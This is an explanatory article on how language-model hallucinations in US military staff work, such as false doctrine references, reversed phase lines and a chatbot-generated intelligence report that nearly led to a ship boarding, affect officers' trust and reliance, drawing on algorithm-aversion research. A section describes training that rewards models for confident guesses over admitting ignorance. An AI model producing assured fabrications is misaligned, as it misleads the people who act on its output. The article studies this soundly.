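# How language model errors change military users' trust and later reliance

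## Language models in military staff work, and what trust in them means

A large language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce new text. US military staffs now use these models to draft documents, search manuals and summarise reports. The output sometimes contains a hallucination, which is a statement that reads as fact but is made up or unsupported by the model's sources. An officer who catches one has to decide how much to rely on the tool afterwards. The officer may err by continuing to rely on a tool that fails at the task, or by dropping one that does most of the work well. Researchers have studied such decisions for decades, mostly with civilians and mostly with older machines such as autopilots and industrial controllers.

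### What a staff produces

A brigade or division commander cannot personally follow every supply convoy, intelligence report and radio net. A staff of officers and sergeants does this for the commander, divided into sections such as personnel, intelligence, operations and logistics. They collect information, work out what the unit could do, write down what the commander decides and track whether it is carried out.

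Military staffs share a common reference in doctrine, the published principles, procedures and terms by which a force operates. According to Task & Purpose, the manuals written at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, eventually define almost every aspect of Army life and missions. Doctrine also gives words fixed meanings. In the US Army, to "seize" a bridge and to "secure" it are different tasks, so a unit given the wrong verb may carry out the wrong task.

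When a staff receives a mission, it develops courses of action, which are possible plans for which units go where, when and for what purpose. It plays them through against the enemy's likely responses, compares them and presents them to the commander, who picks one. The operations order turns that choice into instructions for subordinate units. In the American format, it has five paragraphs (situation, mission, execution, sustainment, command and signal), with details in annexes. It also sets control measures, such as the boundaries and phase lines on a map that keep friendly units from running into or firing on each other. Subordinate staffs base their own orders on the one they receive, so a false unit name or a misplaced boundary can pass down through several levels of command.

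A language model could help at nearly every step of military staff work. In *Trust but Verify*, Perry (2026), an Air Force officer, lists possible uses: pulling tasks and constraints out of a higher headquarters' order, generating several courses of action, simulating the enemy's reaction, building the comparison matrix, and drafting annexes from earlier examples. Perry completed the paper in 2025, before the Pentagon had a department-wide platform, and the list shows what Perry thought feasible, not what staffs actually do.

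### The tools now in use

The main platform is GenAI.mil, which opened on December 9, 2025 with one model, Google's Gemini. On August 31, 2026, the Pentagon added military versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and of Grok, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. A dispute over contractual limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons kept Anthropic's Claude off the platform. GenAI.mil handles controlled unclassified information, which Oliverio (2026), in *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*, describes as sensitive material that is not classified but needs specific safeguards. More than 2 million people used the platform in a single week, according to Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026).

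Military staff use language models mostly for paperwork. The Department of War describes the military ChatGPT as a tool for document-heavy tasks in planning, policy, logistics and administration. In Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), an OpenAI official suggested using it to reconcile supply and maintenance updates or draft transportation requirements, and officials from the company and the Pentagon said they did not want the platform's models used for combat. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a person familiar with uses at OpenAI, who said that the vast majority of military work is unclassified and much of it routine. But the department's description also includes planning, and *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) reports that a task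 force has been streamlining workflows for the 82nd Airborne Division and XVIII Airborne Corps. The effect of AI on soldiers and commanders closer to the fighting was "still taking shape" when Heininger (2025) wrote *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*.

*Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* (Stenson, 2026), an Army release, gives the Fort Leavenworth doctrine writers' own account of how they use AI. One tool searches hundreds of texts for historical episodes that illustrate a doctrinal point, a job that could once take days. Writers also use models for grammar, readability and first ideas. In one case a model produced three paragraphs and the writers kept one sentence, which they thought was very good. The directorate gives everyone basic training, puts a more expert user in each division, and requires people to review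 every line a model produces.

Line-by-line review catches only the errors that the reviewer knows enough to spot or takes the trouble to look up. In an example from the same release, a model used an outdated manual to write a question for a doctrine test. The person preparing the test noticed only because he or she was an expert on the topic.

### Why a false reference looks like a true one

Developers first train a model to imitate a huge collection of text. Some features of that text follow a pattern. A reference to an Army manual has a publication number and a paragraph number, and a battalion's name has a number, a type and often a parent regiment. These forms appear thousands of times, and the model reproduces them almost without fault. No pattern determines which paragraph contains which rule, so the model can get that right only if the fact appeared in the training text, preferably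 more than once. If it did not, the most probable continuations still have the right form, and the model produces a well-formed reference to a paragraph that does not exist or concerns something else.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show this by asking three popular chatbots for the title of first author Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a plausible computer science title and a year, and every title and year was wrong. Another model, asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different dates in three attempts.

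They also derive a lower limit on such errors. Suppose the model's own probabilities serve to sort statements into valid and invalid, where half the statements are true and half are plausible errors picked at random. Then, for a model fresh from this first stage of training,

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid outputs and |E| is the number of plausible false ones. The term δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those of the training text, and ordinary training keeps it small. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is also small. The limit therefore depends mainly on the sorting error, and a model that cannot tell true statements from false ones of the same form will produce false ones. For facts without a pattern, the limit depends on what share of them appear exactly once in the training data. If 20%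 of birthdays do, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Much of what a staff needs is rarer than that. The phase lines for next month's exercise appear in no training text whatever.

Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce such errors, but the tests they use to compare models tend to reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine mark answers right or wrong and give nothing for "I don't know". On such a test, a model with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining. They propose that test instructions state a confidence threshold and a penalty for wrong answers. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer would lose the model nine points, so answering would score better on average than abstaining only if the model were more than 90% likely to be right.

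The confident tone has a related cause. Developers also train models on human ratings, and raters often prefer a fluent, assured answer to a hedged one, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out. An assured fabrication can therefore earn a higher reward than an admission of ignorance. Researchers can partly recover a model's uncertainty from its internal activations, or by asking it related questions and checking whether the answers conflict. But a staff officer sees only one finished answer, which reads the same whether or not the model was uncertain. Precise details don't help the officer judge, because the model can produce an exact paragraph number as easily as a vague reference.

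One of the Leavenworth writers compares the tool to a resourceful and motivated young officer who might not know everything. The comparison is fair about the tool's usefulness, but not about how it handles gaps in its knowledge. A lieutenant who is unsure will usually hesitate or look up the answer, and the hesitation shows the listener that the lieutenant is unsure.

### How far better models and document search help

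Better models remove some errors. Kalai and colleagues report that one DeepSeek model repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while a related model that reasons step by step counted them correctly. But reasoning cannot supply a fact that the model never had. The usual remedy for that is document retrieval, in which software searches a store of files and gives the model the matching passages along with the question. A staff can put its current order in the store, which makes the order's phase lines available to the model.

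Some errors remain even with retrieval. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, separates output that contradicts the supplied material from output that contradicts the outside world. Retrieval is aimed mainly at the second kind. The model can still misreport the passage it was given. For example, its summary might state that a regulator rejected a vaccine when, according to the article, the regulator approved it. The search can also return the wrong document. That may be what happened with the test question from the outdated manual, though DefenseScoop's *Army says it's using AI to help produce doctrine* (2026) found it unclear what data the Army's tools were drawing on. Strictly, a question faithful to an old manual is not a hallucination, because a source supports it, but it would have looked the same to the person taking the test.

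The Army reported in February 2026 that models were improving but still invented facts or confused their sources, even as the new tools gained access to the directorate's databases. Researchers were still working on the underlying fault that autumn. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) examines why models answer instead of abstaining, using ten small open models, none of them on GenAI.mil. An error rate from any one test would be a poor guide to the rate at a headquarters, because it depends on how rare the facts are and whether the right document is in the document store.

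Researchers disagree about whether hallucination can ever be eliminated. Cossio relays a proof that every computable language model must hallucinate on some questions. The proof counts any departure from the single correct output as a hallucination, which would seem to include "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues reject the conclusion because a system that answers from a fixed database and otherwise declines to answer would never hallucinate. Such a system would be of little use for drafting an order. On either view, the tools a staff has now will sometimes be wrong, and the wording of their output will not show where.

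### Trust and reliance

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with machines, is the source of the standard vocabulary. It defines trust as an attitude, the user's expectation that a machine will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. For a language model, this means expecting it to do a given task correctly. Reliance, by contrast, is behaviour. Reliance on an autopilot is roughly on or off, but reliance on a model's text varies by degree, because the user can accept a draft, check it, correct it or ignore it.

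Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. Lee and See adopt a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. Workload, time, effort and users' confidence in their own skill all affect whether trust leads to reliance.

Suppose a major in a brigade operations section tells everyone that the chatbot makes things up and that he does not trust it. With an annex due in forty minutes, he has it write the sustainment paragraph and pastes the text in unread. He would score as a sceptic on a questionnaire, but a record of his keystrokes would show that he relied on the tool completely. A captain in the same section may think highly of the tool but never open it, because logging in takes longer than typing the paragraph. A study that measured only reported trust would misjudge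 how much both officers rely on the tool, so reported trust alone is weak evidence that errors drive users away.

Lee and See also write that users may base their trust in a machine on its performance (what it has done so far), its process (how it works) or its purpose (what its designers built it for), and that trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile. Users of a language model have little beyond performance to go on, because the process is opaque even to specialists and the purpose is so general that it excludes almost nothing. Reputation partly makes up for this, since people base their initial trust on other people's experience, including gossip. An officer may therefore distrust the tool because of an error that someone else encountered.

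### Whether trust fits the tool

Three further terms describe how well trust matches what the machine can do. Calibration is the match between trust and the machine's capability. Trust that exceeds capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. Specificity is how far trust applies to a particular function or moment rather than to the system as a whole. The invented figures below show how trust can be good by one of these measures and poor by another. Each user's column gives the share of outputs that the user expects to be correct.

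| Task | Actually correct | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting grammar | 95% | 75% | 78% | 65% |
| Summarising a report | 80% | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Citing a manual paragraph | 50% | 75% | 72% | 20% |

User A's trust is right on average but wrong for every task, with too little trust in the tool's grammar and far too much in its citations, so it lacks specificity. User B distinguishes between the tasks, but B's trust differs by only 6 points where the tool's performance differs by 45, which is poor resolution. User C's trust reflects the full differences in performance but is too low throughout, so only its calibration is poor.

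Trust can also be specific to a time. A user who formed an opinion of GenAI.mil when it offered only Gemini needs a new one for the models added in August 2026. Some users do trust different models for different tasks. A defence official told Nextgov that they liked Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for text.

Poor fit leads to two kinds of bad reliance, which Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to stop monitoring the machine or to make biased decisions. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Disuse is the rejection of a capable machine, as when some paper mill operators refused automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. Overtrust commonly produces misuse and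 distrust commonly produces disuse, but people can also misuse a tool they distrust, as the major with the annex did.

Refusing to use a language model counts as disuse only where using it would have given a better result, after allowing for the time it takes to check the output. A planner who stops asking for paragraph references after getting two false ones, but still uses the model to correct grammar, has probably judged the model about right.

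## Which errors users notice and which pass unseen

The planner who stopped asking for paragraph references first had to find out that two of them were false. If nobody had opened the manual, the planner would have gone on using the tool's references as before. An error can lower trust in a tool only when somebody recognises it, whether that is the user or a colleague who passes the story on. So what experience teaches a user is not the tool's actual error rate but an observed one:

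observed error rate = actual error rate × share of errors recognised

The share of errors that users notice can differ so much between tasks that they misjudge which tasks a model does best. In an invented example, a model makes 40 grammar corrections and 40 statements about what various units can do. Two of the corrections are wrong, and the officer using the model notices both. Eight of the statements about units are wrong, and the officer notices one. The officer therefore observes an error rate of 5% for grammar and 2.5% for units, while the actual rates are 5% and 20%. Even an officer who learned conscientiously from this experience would trust the model more on units, where it makes four times as many errors.

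The user must also trace the error to the tool. If a battalion arrives 45 minutes late because of a wrong timing in its order, its commander may blame the road or the drivers and trust the model that produced the timing as much as before. Users can also mistake a correct answer for an error. An officer who remembers a paragraph number from an old edition of a manual may mark the model's correct reference as false and trust the tool less as a result.

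### What it takes to catch each kind of error

Anyone can catch some errors in a staff's documents by looking up the facts, but only someone who already knows the answer will notice others.

| Error | What exposes it | Who can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| False doctrine reference | Reading the cited paragraph in the current manual | Anyone with the manual |
| Invented control measure | Searching the order it supposedly comes from | Anyone with the order |
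| Invented unit capability | Knowing the unit, or asking it | Mostly people who work with the unit |
| Wrong terrain fact or reversed phase lines | Plotting the plan on a map | Anyone who reads maps well |
| Wrong travel time | Calculating it again | Anyone who knows how a convoy moves |
| Task missing from a summary | Reading the whole source | Nobody who reads only the summary |

Users can check a doctrine reference against the manual, but a quick look exposes a false one only when the cited paragraph does not exist. The paragraph may exist but concern something else, or the rule may be real but come from a different manual or from an edition that the Army has since replaced, like the outdated manual behind the faulty test question at Fort Leavenworth. A reader who checks only that the paragraph number exists will miss all of these errors. Asking a second model is a weak substitute for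 opening the manual, since models trained on much the same text can produce the same false reference.

Manuals don't show what a particular unit can do this week. For example, a draft order might have an engineer company bridging a 60-metre gap when it can't, because two of its vehicles are in the workshop. Published tables list only the equipment that a company of that type should have. The brigade engineer would notice the error at once, but other readers would see no reason to call and check.

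Map and arithmetic errors fall somewhere between the two. Anyone on the staff can check for them in principle, but a careless check can confirm the mistake. For example, a column of 150 vehicles, spaced 100 metres apart, drives 40 kilometres at 20 kilometres an hour. The first vehicle arrives after two hours, but the column is about 15 kilometres long, so the last arrives 45 minutes later. A draft that allows two hours for the whole column is 45 minutes short, and an officer who checks it by dividing distance by speed will also get two hours.

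Omissions, which are not strictly hallucinations because the model has invented nothing, are even harder to notice. A wrong statement gives the reader something to check, but a summary that leaves out one of the division's tasks reads as smoothly as a complete one. Only someone who reads the original order will find the omission, and the summary was meant to save people from reading it. All these checks take time, which also affects whether the tool is worth using.

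### Errors that a brigade staff caught

Three Army captains, Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, described several of these kinds of errors in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. They served on the staff of the 3rd Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division, during a 2026 exercise at the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana. The staff used AI tools throughout planning and produced three complete brigade orders in about 23 hours each. In one session, the lead plans officer talked through a defensive operation at a map for twenty minutes while the intelligence and fire support officers added details. Software transcribed the talk, and thirty minutes later the staff had an AI-generated draft order in the correct format.

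Over the planning cycle, the tools produced wrong unit designations, phase lines in reverse order, plausible names for control measures that did not appear in the original order, and travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes. The captains write that any one of these errors could have led to friendly fire, a missed link-up or a loss of coordination at a critical moment if it had been published and carried out. The section chiefs, who each run a part of the staff, caught the errors before that could happen.

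The captains credit training and discipline. Their section chiefs did not accept a draft as correct until someone had validated it, and "a polished paragraph is not a correct paragraph", as the Modern War Institute article puts it. That explanation is plausible, but the staff also had an advantage that many users lack. They already knew what the tool was writing up, which is about the best position for spotting an error. The plans officer, the operations officer and the commander had worked out the courses of action by hand at the map, without asking the AI for any. When a draft put the phase lines in the wrong order, it contradicted a plan that people in the room had just made.

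The staff did not have that advantage when a new mission arrived, because it was only beginning to learn what the division wanted. It used a tool to extract tasks, constraints and deadlines from the division's order, and sent its battalions a first warning order within an hour. The captains judged this faster and less error-prone than reading the order by hand, though they give no figures and say that people still had to validate the result. A missing task would have been much harder to notice at that stage than a reversed phase line was later.

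The captains also give no count of the errors, and they could list only the ones that somebody caught. Two reviewers working separately on the same drafts could have produced a rough estimate of the rest. For example, if one found 12 errors and the other found 10, with 8 in common, the second reviewer would have found two thirds of the errors that the first one found. If the second reviewer also found two thirds of all the errors, the total would be 15. The reviewers would have found 14 of these between them, so both would have missed one. The real number missed would probably be larger, because errors that are hard for one reviewer to see tend to be hard for the other.

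After seeing these errors, the captains still recommended that brigades use AI "aggressively" for five kinds of work, including drafting orders, provided that a named person validates each type of product. One of the three was the brigade's innovation officer, so they may already have been more favourable to AI than the average staff officer. Their account shows that people can catch potentially lethal errors and keep using the tool that made them, but it does not show how many of their colleagues felt the same way.

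### An error that almost led to a boarding

In the second case, the user asked a question without knowing the answer. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program, but the cargo had been misidentified.

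An analyst working for a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, or cargo list. Schuler (2026) reports in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence and produced the wrong identification. The analyst did not detect the error, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report and sent it up the chain of command, where commanders treated it as accurate. Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board by the time officials called off the operation.

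Each step made the error harder to see. The analyst had intelligence about the manifest and could have compared it with the chatbot's answer. Readers of the finished report saw a conclusion in a familiar format, which, as Schuler notes, apparently made it look like a conventional intelligence product. Readers can normally assume that an analyst weighed the evidence before writing such a product, but here the format came from a second request to a machine. More people read the report as it moved up, but each could reasonably suppose that someone earlier had checked it.

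Unnamed officials discovered the error when they looked more closely at the report just before the planned operation, according to a long passage of CNN's text reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). They found that the analyst had generated the report with the help of AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* instead attributes the discovery to a special operations command analyst, probably because it misread CNN's sentence, in which the analyst is the person who put the report together.

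The officials had to discover both that the report was wrong and that a chatbot was behind it. If they had found only the error, they would have had reason to doubt the analyst but not the tool. A staff that does not record where it used AI will tend to blame the tool's errors on the people who signed the documents. The tool then keeps a better reputation than its performance warrants, and the analyst may end up with a worse one than they deserve.

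CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China* says the chatbot has not been publicly named and that it is unclear whether it was a commercial or government product. An official familiar with military AI told CNN that a government chatbot would probably be a copy of a commercial one with government intelligence added, so it is impossible to tell whether the error came from any of the models on GenAI.mil. The accounts also do not explain why the officials looked again. If they routinely checked such reports, the system worked, though late, but if one of them happened to have a doubt, the next false report might go through.

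The evidence is also narrower than the number of news stories suggests, because they all draw on a CNN report that relied on four anonymous sources. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that US Central Command, whose area includes the Middle East, did not immediately reply either. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reported that on September 22 Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate. Their letter relied on public reports and did not independently establish what had happened.

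US officials told CNN that the military had run into AI hallucinations in cases besides the ship. Schuler also relays CNN's finding that military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output. TechSpot reports that analysts face growing pressure to send out reports faster, which leaves less time for the comparison that the analyst in this case either skipped or did poorly. None of the accounts mentions whether the analyst, or the commanders who nearly acted on the report, changed how they used AI afterwards.

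### Whether a misread manifest is a hallucination

The senators' letter refers to a "potential AI-hallucination", while several headlines leave out "potential". Whether the error was a hallucination depends on what the intelligence contained. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) reviews the terms researchers use for the main possibilities.

Suppose the manifest listed pump parts and the chatbot reported centrifuge parts. That would be an intrinsic hallucination, meaning output that contradicts the source. If the documents did not mention the contents of some crates and the chatbot supplied them anyway, that would be an extrinsic hallucination, meaning output that the source does not support. The analyst could have caught either error by checking the documents for the chatbot's words.

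The chatbot may also have reported every document correctly but drawn a bad conclusion from them. Many industrial goods have both civilian and military uses. A manifest might list high-strength valves, and an intercepted message might mention a buyer with links to a weapons program. Both facts could be accurate without showing that the valves were for a weapon. Oliveira and colleagues call this an inferential error, in which valid premises lead to an invalid conclusion. It counts as a hallucination in the broad sense because the sources do not support the conclusion. But an analyst who looked up each fact would find it in the documents. Catching the error would take someone who knows what such valves are used for and how much an intercepted message can prove.

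If the manifest itself was wrong and the chatbot repeated it faithfully, comparing the answer with the manifest would reveal no error. The senators' letter also cites a similar reported failure, in which an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data in a US strike on Minab, Iran. The output of such a platform would match its own database, so only newer information from elsewhere would reveal the error.

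According to CNN's sources, a chatbot misidentified the cargo, and officials found the mistake when they looked more closely at the underlying intelligence. That fits an unsupported answer better than a false manifest, so "hallucination" is probably a fair term. How officials found the error matters more for trust than what it is called. A commander who learns that the chatbot contradicted a document can order analysts to check its answers against the documents, but that order would help little if the error was actually a bad inference.

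### Fluent answers and missed errors

Both cases involved text that looked professional. Readers cannot check every statement in a long document, so they use its form to decide what to check more closely. This works fairly well with human authors. A lieutenant who puts the five paragraphs of an order in the right place and uses the right verbs has usually had some training, and is more likely to have got the boundaries right too. A language model gets the form right almost every time, so good form is only weak evidence that the content of its text is correct.

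Oliveira and colleagues at the University of Aveiro in Portugal asked human evaluators to assess answers from several anonymised language models over three rounds. From round to round, the researchers made the tasks more demanding and changed how the evaluators recorded their judgements, using tools that ranged from rating scales on many criteria to checklists. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted well-formed wrong answers as credible. Fluent language, orderly structure and plausible-looking citations hid distortions of meaning.

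The evaluators also often mixed up criteria they were supposed to judge separately, such as whether an answer was correct, relevant, consistent and supported by a source. A staff officer reviewing a draft could easily do the same. An invented phase line that appears under the same name in the order, the fires annex and the timeline is consistent. The repetition may reassure the reader, though all three documents could have taken the line from one faulty draft.

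These findings support the idea that people miss more errors when polished answers deal with dense material, but they are weaker evidence that polish itself is the cause. Each round changed both the task and the evaluation method, so the design cannot separate the effect of density from that of a new checklist or of fatigue after two earlier rounds. A cleaner test would show the same false statement to some readers in fluent prose and to others in clumsy prose, and count how many in each group caught it. The tasks were also interdisciplinary rather than military planning, and the evaluators did not have to act on the answers. Section chiefs who have to move troops based on an answer may read it more carefully, but they may also be reading at the end of a 23-hour planning cycle, when fatigue could make them miss more.

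The study also found that the models' errors shifted over the rounds, from plain factual mistakes and unstable reasoning to subtler distortions in fluent text. If better models change in the same way, users will recognise a smaller share of errors as the number of errors falls. Suppose a model makes 20 errors in 200 statements and users recognise half of them, while its successor makes 10 errors in 200 and users recognise one in five. The actual error rate halves, from 10% to 5%, but the rate users observe falls from 5% to 1%. Users would see the new model as five times as reliable when it is only twice as reliable, and they may check it less than they should.

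### Experts see more errors than novices

If recognising an error often takes knowledge, two people can use the same tool for the same work and form different impressions of the tool. Only an expert caught the outdated test question at Fort Leavenworth. The pattern is similar in news. Oliveira and colleagues cite research in which 45% of AI-generated answers had at least one significant problem. Journalists found that the assistants misquoted or fabricated sources, but the public perceived their fluent narratives as credible.

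Suppose a major with fifteen years in logistics and a newly arrived lieutenant each review the same 200 statements about supply from a language model, of which 20 are wrong. The major recognises 15 of the errors and the lieutenant 3, so the major sees an error rate of 7.5% and the lieutenant 1.5%, when the true rate is 10%. If both began with the same trust in the model and lost the same amount for every error they saw, the major would lose five times as much. A commander who asked both for their opinion might conclude that the major dislikes technology, although the major's impression of the error rate is much more accurate.

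This prediction comes from arithmetic, not an experiment, and its weak point is the assumption that every error reduces trust by the same amount. An expert may have expected errors and so be less disappointed by them. The errors may also do an expert less harm, since someone who spots a wrong fuel figure at a glance can correct it in seconds. The major, who sees 15 errors, might notice that nearly all of them concern consumption rates and keep using the tool for everything else, while the lieutenant, who sees 3, has too few to find such a pattern. The section chiefs at Fort Polk were experts who caught serious errors, and the captains who worked with them still wanted more AI in the planning process afterward. So experts probably see more errors in their own field, but whether they also rely on the tool less depends on how they interpret those errors.

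If experts stop using the tool, a headquarters could get a misleading picture of it. Drafting would pass to the people who recognise the fewest errors, so reports of errors would drop even though the tool had not changed, and a commander could easily conclude that it had improved. The major can prevent some of this by telling the lieutenant which figures were wrong and how to check them, since an error that a colleague points out is as visible as one the lieutenant finds alone.

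## Whether people forgive machines less than they forgive people

An officer reviewing two draft annexes finds the same false paragraph reference in both. A language model wrote one annex and a lieutenant wrote the other. If the officer now loses more trust in the model than in the lieutenant, although the mistake is identical, that is asymmetric forgiveness. Its size is the difference between two losses:

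asymmetry = (trust in the machine before − after) − (trust in the person before − after)

The asymmetry compares only how much trust the model and the lieutenant lose, so it does not depend on whom the officer trusted more at the start. On a trust scale of 1 to 5, one officer might give the model 3 and the lieutenant 4, then lower both ratings by a point. This officer trusts the lieutenant more but forgives both equally, so the asymmetry is zero. Another officer might start with 4.5 for the model and 3.5 for the lieutenant, and end with 3 for both. The model loses 1.5 points and the lieutenant 0.5, so the asymmetry is 1 point, even though this officer never trusted the model less than the lieutenant.

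Researchers use "algorithm aversion" for two different attitudes, which causes a good deal of confusion. Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova (2021), in *To err is human, not algorithmic*, use it for the tendency to trust and use an algorithm less than a human after seeing each make an error. Antoniou (2025) uses it for a biased assessment of algorithms in general, whether or not they have erred. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) coined the term in *Algorithm Aversion* for choosing a human forecaster over an algorithm that forecasts better.

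*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a later paper by the same three researchers about letting users adjust an algorithm's output, cites a survey of 240 firms. Many did not use algorithms for forecasting, and those that did made fewer forecasting errors. The survey result does not show whether the other firms had given up on algorithms after a bad forecast or had never wanted them, so it is not evidence for either attitude in particular.

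### The 2015 experiments

Dietvorst and colleagues begin with the example of a driver who leaves the usual route on a hunch and gets to work 20 minutes late. They argue that most people would shrug off this mistake, but many would hesitate to use a GPS device again if it had made the same one. They tested the idea in five studies (1, 2, 3a, 3b and 4), with final samples of 361, 206, 410, 1,036 and 354 people, respectively. Three of the studies took place in a university laboratory, where the average participant was in their early twenties, and the two largest used paid online workers.

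In Study 1, participants acted as business school admissions officers. They saw real past students' application data, such as test scores, interview quality and work experience, and forecast each student's success as a percentile among classmates. The researchers told them that thoughtful analysts had built a statistical model to make the same forecasts from the same data.

Participants were then randomly assigned to one of four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true result after each. Another watched the model make 15 forecasts, again with the true results. A third made its own forecasts and saw the model's beside them, and a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result. The choice covered all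 ten, so nobody could switch halfway or average the two.

The other studies varied this design. In Study 2, all 206 participants saw both sets of forecasts, and the rules for pay were different. Studies 3a and 3b used a different task, ranking US states by their number of departing airline passengers, with ten practice forecasts and one paid forecast. Study 4 used the task about students again but replaced the participant's own forecasts with another person's.

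The model was more accurate than the participants in every study, but it was far from perfect. In the practice rounds of Study 1, the model was off by 23 percentiles on average and the participants by 27. In Study 3b, the model was off by about 4 ranks and the participants by about 8. Participants in every condition would have earned more by choosing the model.

*An example data analysis* and *Reproducing the original findings* recompute the choices in Studies 1 and 3b from the original data:

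| What participants saw before choosing | Study 1: chose the model | Study 3b: chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 59 of 91 (65%) | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Their own results (human) | 57 of 90 (63%) | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| The model's results (model) | 23 of 90 (26%) | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both (model-and-human) | 21 of 90 (23%) | 106 of 255 (42%) |

In Study 1, 64% of the people who had not seen the model's results chose the model, against 24% of those who had. In Study 3b, the figures were 57% and 43%. In both studies, the share of people who chose their own judgement over the model's differed by only about 2 points between those who had seen their own results and those who had not.

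People in the model-and-human condition had the best information, and across the five studies 83% of them saw the model outperform the human. They were still among the least likely to choose the model. Even those who saw it do better chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform, although in Study 3a that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the task. The drop was 40 points in the student task and 14 points in the airline passenger task, where the model's lead was much larger. Even the smaller drop turned a majority for the model into a minority.

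### Confidence and the expectation of perfection

Participants also rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot). The next table compares the ratings of people who had seen a forecaster's results with those of people who had not. Its figures are averages of the means that Dietvorst and colleagues published. The table omits Study 2 because all its participants saw both forecasters' results.

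| Study | Who the human was | Change in confidence in the model | Change in confidence in the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The participant | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| 3a | The participant | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| 3b | The participant | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| 4 | Another person | −0.4 | −0.2 |

Confidence in the model fell by a statistically significant amount in all four studies, but confidence in the human did so only in Study 4. This is close to the definition of asymmetric forgiveness, except that the two forecasters made different mistakes. The human's were larger, so confidence in the human should have fallen more if people judged mistakes by size alone.

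Participants also started out more confident in the model. In Study 1, the control group rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 and in themselves at 2.70. After seeing the model's results, people were about equally confident in both, yet most bet on the human. Across the studies, most participants who rated the two forecasters equally chose the human. These users therefore stop choosing a model well before they think it is worse than a person, because they choose it only if it seems better.

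The usual explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect. They assume that a person will sometimes make mistakes, so they learn little from one mistake, but they expect a working machine to be right every time and take an error as a sign that it is broken. Participants did have very high expectations. The control group in Study 3b thought the model would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and that they themselves would get 17, when the model actually got 6 and they got 2.

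The changes in these estimates fit the explanation less well, because people lowered their expectations of the model and of themselves by the same proportion. People who had seen the model's results expected it to get 15 states exactly right, half the control group's estimate. People who had seen their own results expected to get 8 exactly right, also half the control group's estimate. Those who had seen only the model's errors lowered their estimate for themselves too, to 9. They had probably learned that the task was hard, which is a reasonable conclusion to draw when a good forecaster makes errors.

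Participants did not report much disappointment either. In Study 3a, they rated how the model had performed against their expectations, from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better). Among those who had seen it perform, the average ratings were 2.99 and 3.11, close to the midpoint. These ratings are weak evidence either way, because confidence fell least in that study and participants gave them after making their choice.

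In every condition where the researchers asked, people thought the model was more likely than the human to make a perfect prediction. This counts against the explanation that people pick the human because only a human might get a forecast exactly right. In Study 3b, even among people who thought the model was more likely to be perfect, 63% of those who had not seen its results chose it, compared with 55% of those who had.

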